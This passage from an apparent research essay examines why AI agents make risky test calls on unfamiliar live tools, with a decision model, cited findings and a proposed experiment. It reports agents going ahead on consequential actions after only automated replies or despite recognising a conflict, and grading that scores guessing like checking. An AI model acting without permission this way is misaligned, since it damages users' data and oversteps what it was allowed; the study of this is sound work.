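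The model often asked the user for permission (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of these cases it had recognised that the messages were automated. An agent that asks an administrator about sync_contacts and gets an out-of-office reply does not have permission either.

The earlier decision model shows how accurate an agent's belief about its surroundings has to be. Suppose an agent tests sync_contacts in an account it believes is a test account, and the call would do all of its damage if the account were live. The test's exposure, *q*, is the probability that the agent is wrong about the account. With the earlier numbers and a detection rate of 0.9, the test is worth 4.5 − 50*q* dollars on average. If the agent is wrong 5% of the time, the test gains $2. If it is wrong 40% of the time, the test loses $15.50, however confident the agent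 is. The agent needs to be right more than 91% of the time for the test to be better than leaving the tool alone.

### Habit or missing information

Careless trials have two plausible explanations. Agents may have learned the habit in training environments that reset, where the only harm from a trial is a little lost time, as with ToolCompass. Or the interface may never have given them the information they needed to judge the risk.

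Several findings are hard to explain by missing information alone. The *ClashBench* agents that recognised a conflict and went ahead already had the information they needed. Tang and colleagues' verifier had no additional facts about the tools, yet it prevented many risky actions. Training also matters, because GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the same workplace tasks. OpenAI says it trains Astra to be careful with consequential actions.

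Scoring methods could encourage agents to proceed rather than check or abstain. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that in AgentBench's database tasks, an agent that guesses a record number correctly gets the same score as one that checks it first. They also cite a finding that graders of web agents give zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card.

This evidence doesn't show that resets in particular cause the problem. Tang and colleagues instead suspect that it arises because developers did most safety training in conversations rather than in tasks with tools. But *GrandGuard* (2026) found a similar gap in ordinary chatbots. Many models judged prompts involving elderly people to be unsafe and then gave unsafe answers to them. Claude Sonnet models were the main exception. Conversational safety training therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's answers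 will match its own safety judgments, even in conversation.

The strongest evidence that agents misjudge risk because they lack information is AISI's experiment, in which clearer instructions reduced attacks from 12% of runs to 0.4%. The confirmation policy also more than halved GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate of unwanted outcomes. But an instruction can also work by reminding a model of what it already knows. In a sample of GPT-6 Astra's riskier runs, though, the model always considered what was in scope, so it had not simply forgotten to do so.

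When an agent recognises a danger and proceeds anyway, habit is probably a better explanation than lack of information. With sync_contacts, the agent does lack information, but it can notice that it doesn't know. If it runs a live trial when it could ask the administrator, the lack of documentation doesn't explain that choice.

### An experiment that would measure risky trials

None of these studies measures how often agents make risky test calls on live tools. To find out, researchers could run working contact, calendar and payment services on disposable data and give agents ordinary tasks that require these services. Each unfamiliar tool would have a harmless version and a damaging one, with the same name and description. The agent could check a tool by asking an administrator, reading the source code or using a test account, but it could also call the live tool.

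The researchers would independently vary the information agents get and the training they have had. Half of the agents would get accurate information about side effects, and half would get only the bare description. Within each half, some agents would have trained in environments where a reset erased all consequences. The others would have started from the same model but trained where damage persisted and reduced their reward. If habit is the main cause, the second kind of training should reduce live trials even when the description is bare. If information is the main cause, accurate descriptions should help both kinds of agent about equally.

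Researchers could use logs to measure how often an agent tried a damaging tool on the live service even though it had a safer option, what the trial changed, and whether the agent noticed and reported the damage. To classify the failures, it would be useful to follow *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), which distinguishes agents that never recognise a risk from agents that recognise it and proceed. If one group made risky trials in 10% of runs and another in 20%, a study with about 200 runs per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

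Some agents would suspect that the services were fake, so the researchers should also study ordinary deployments. They could search the logs for agents' first calls to tools that can change data, pick out those with invented arguments, and compare the service's state before and after each call.
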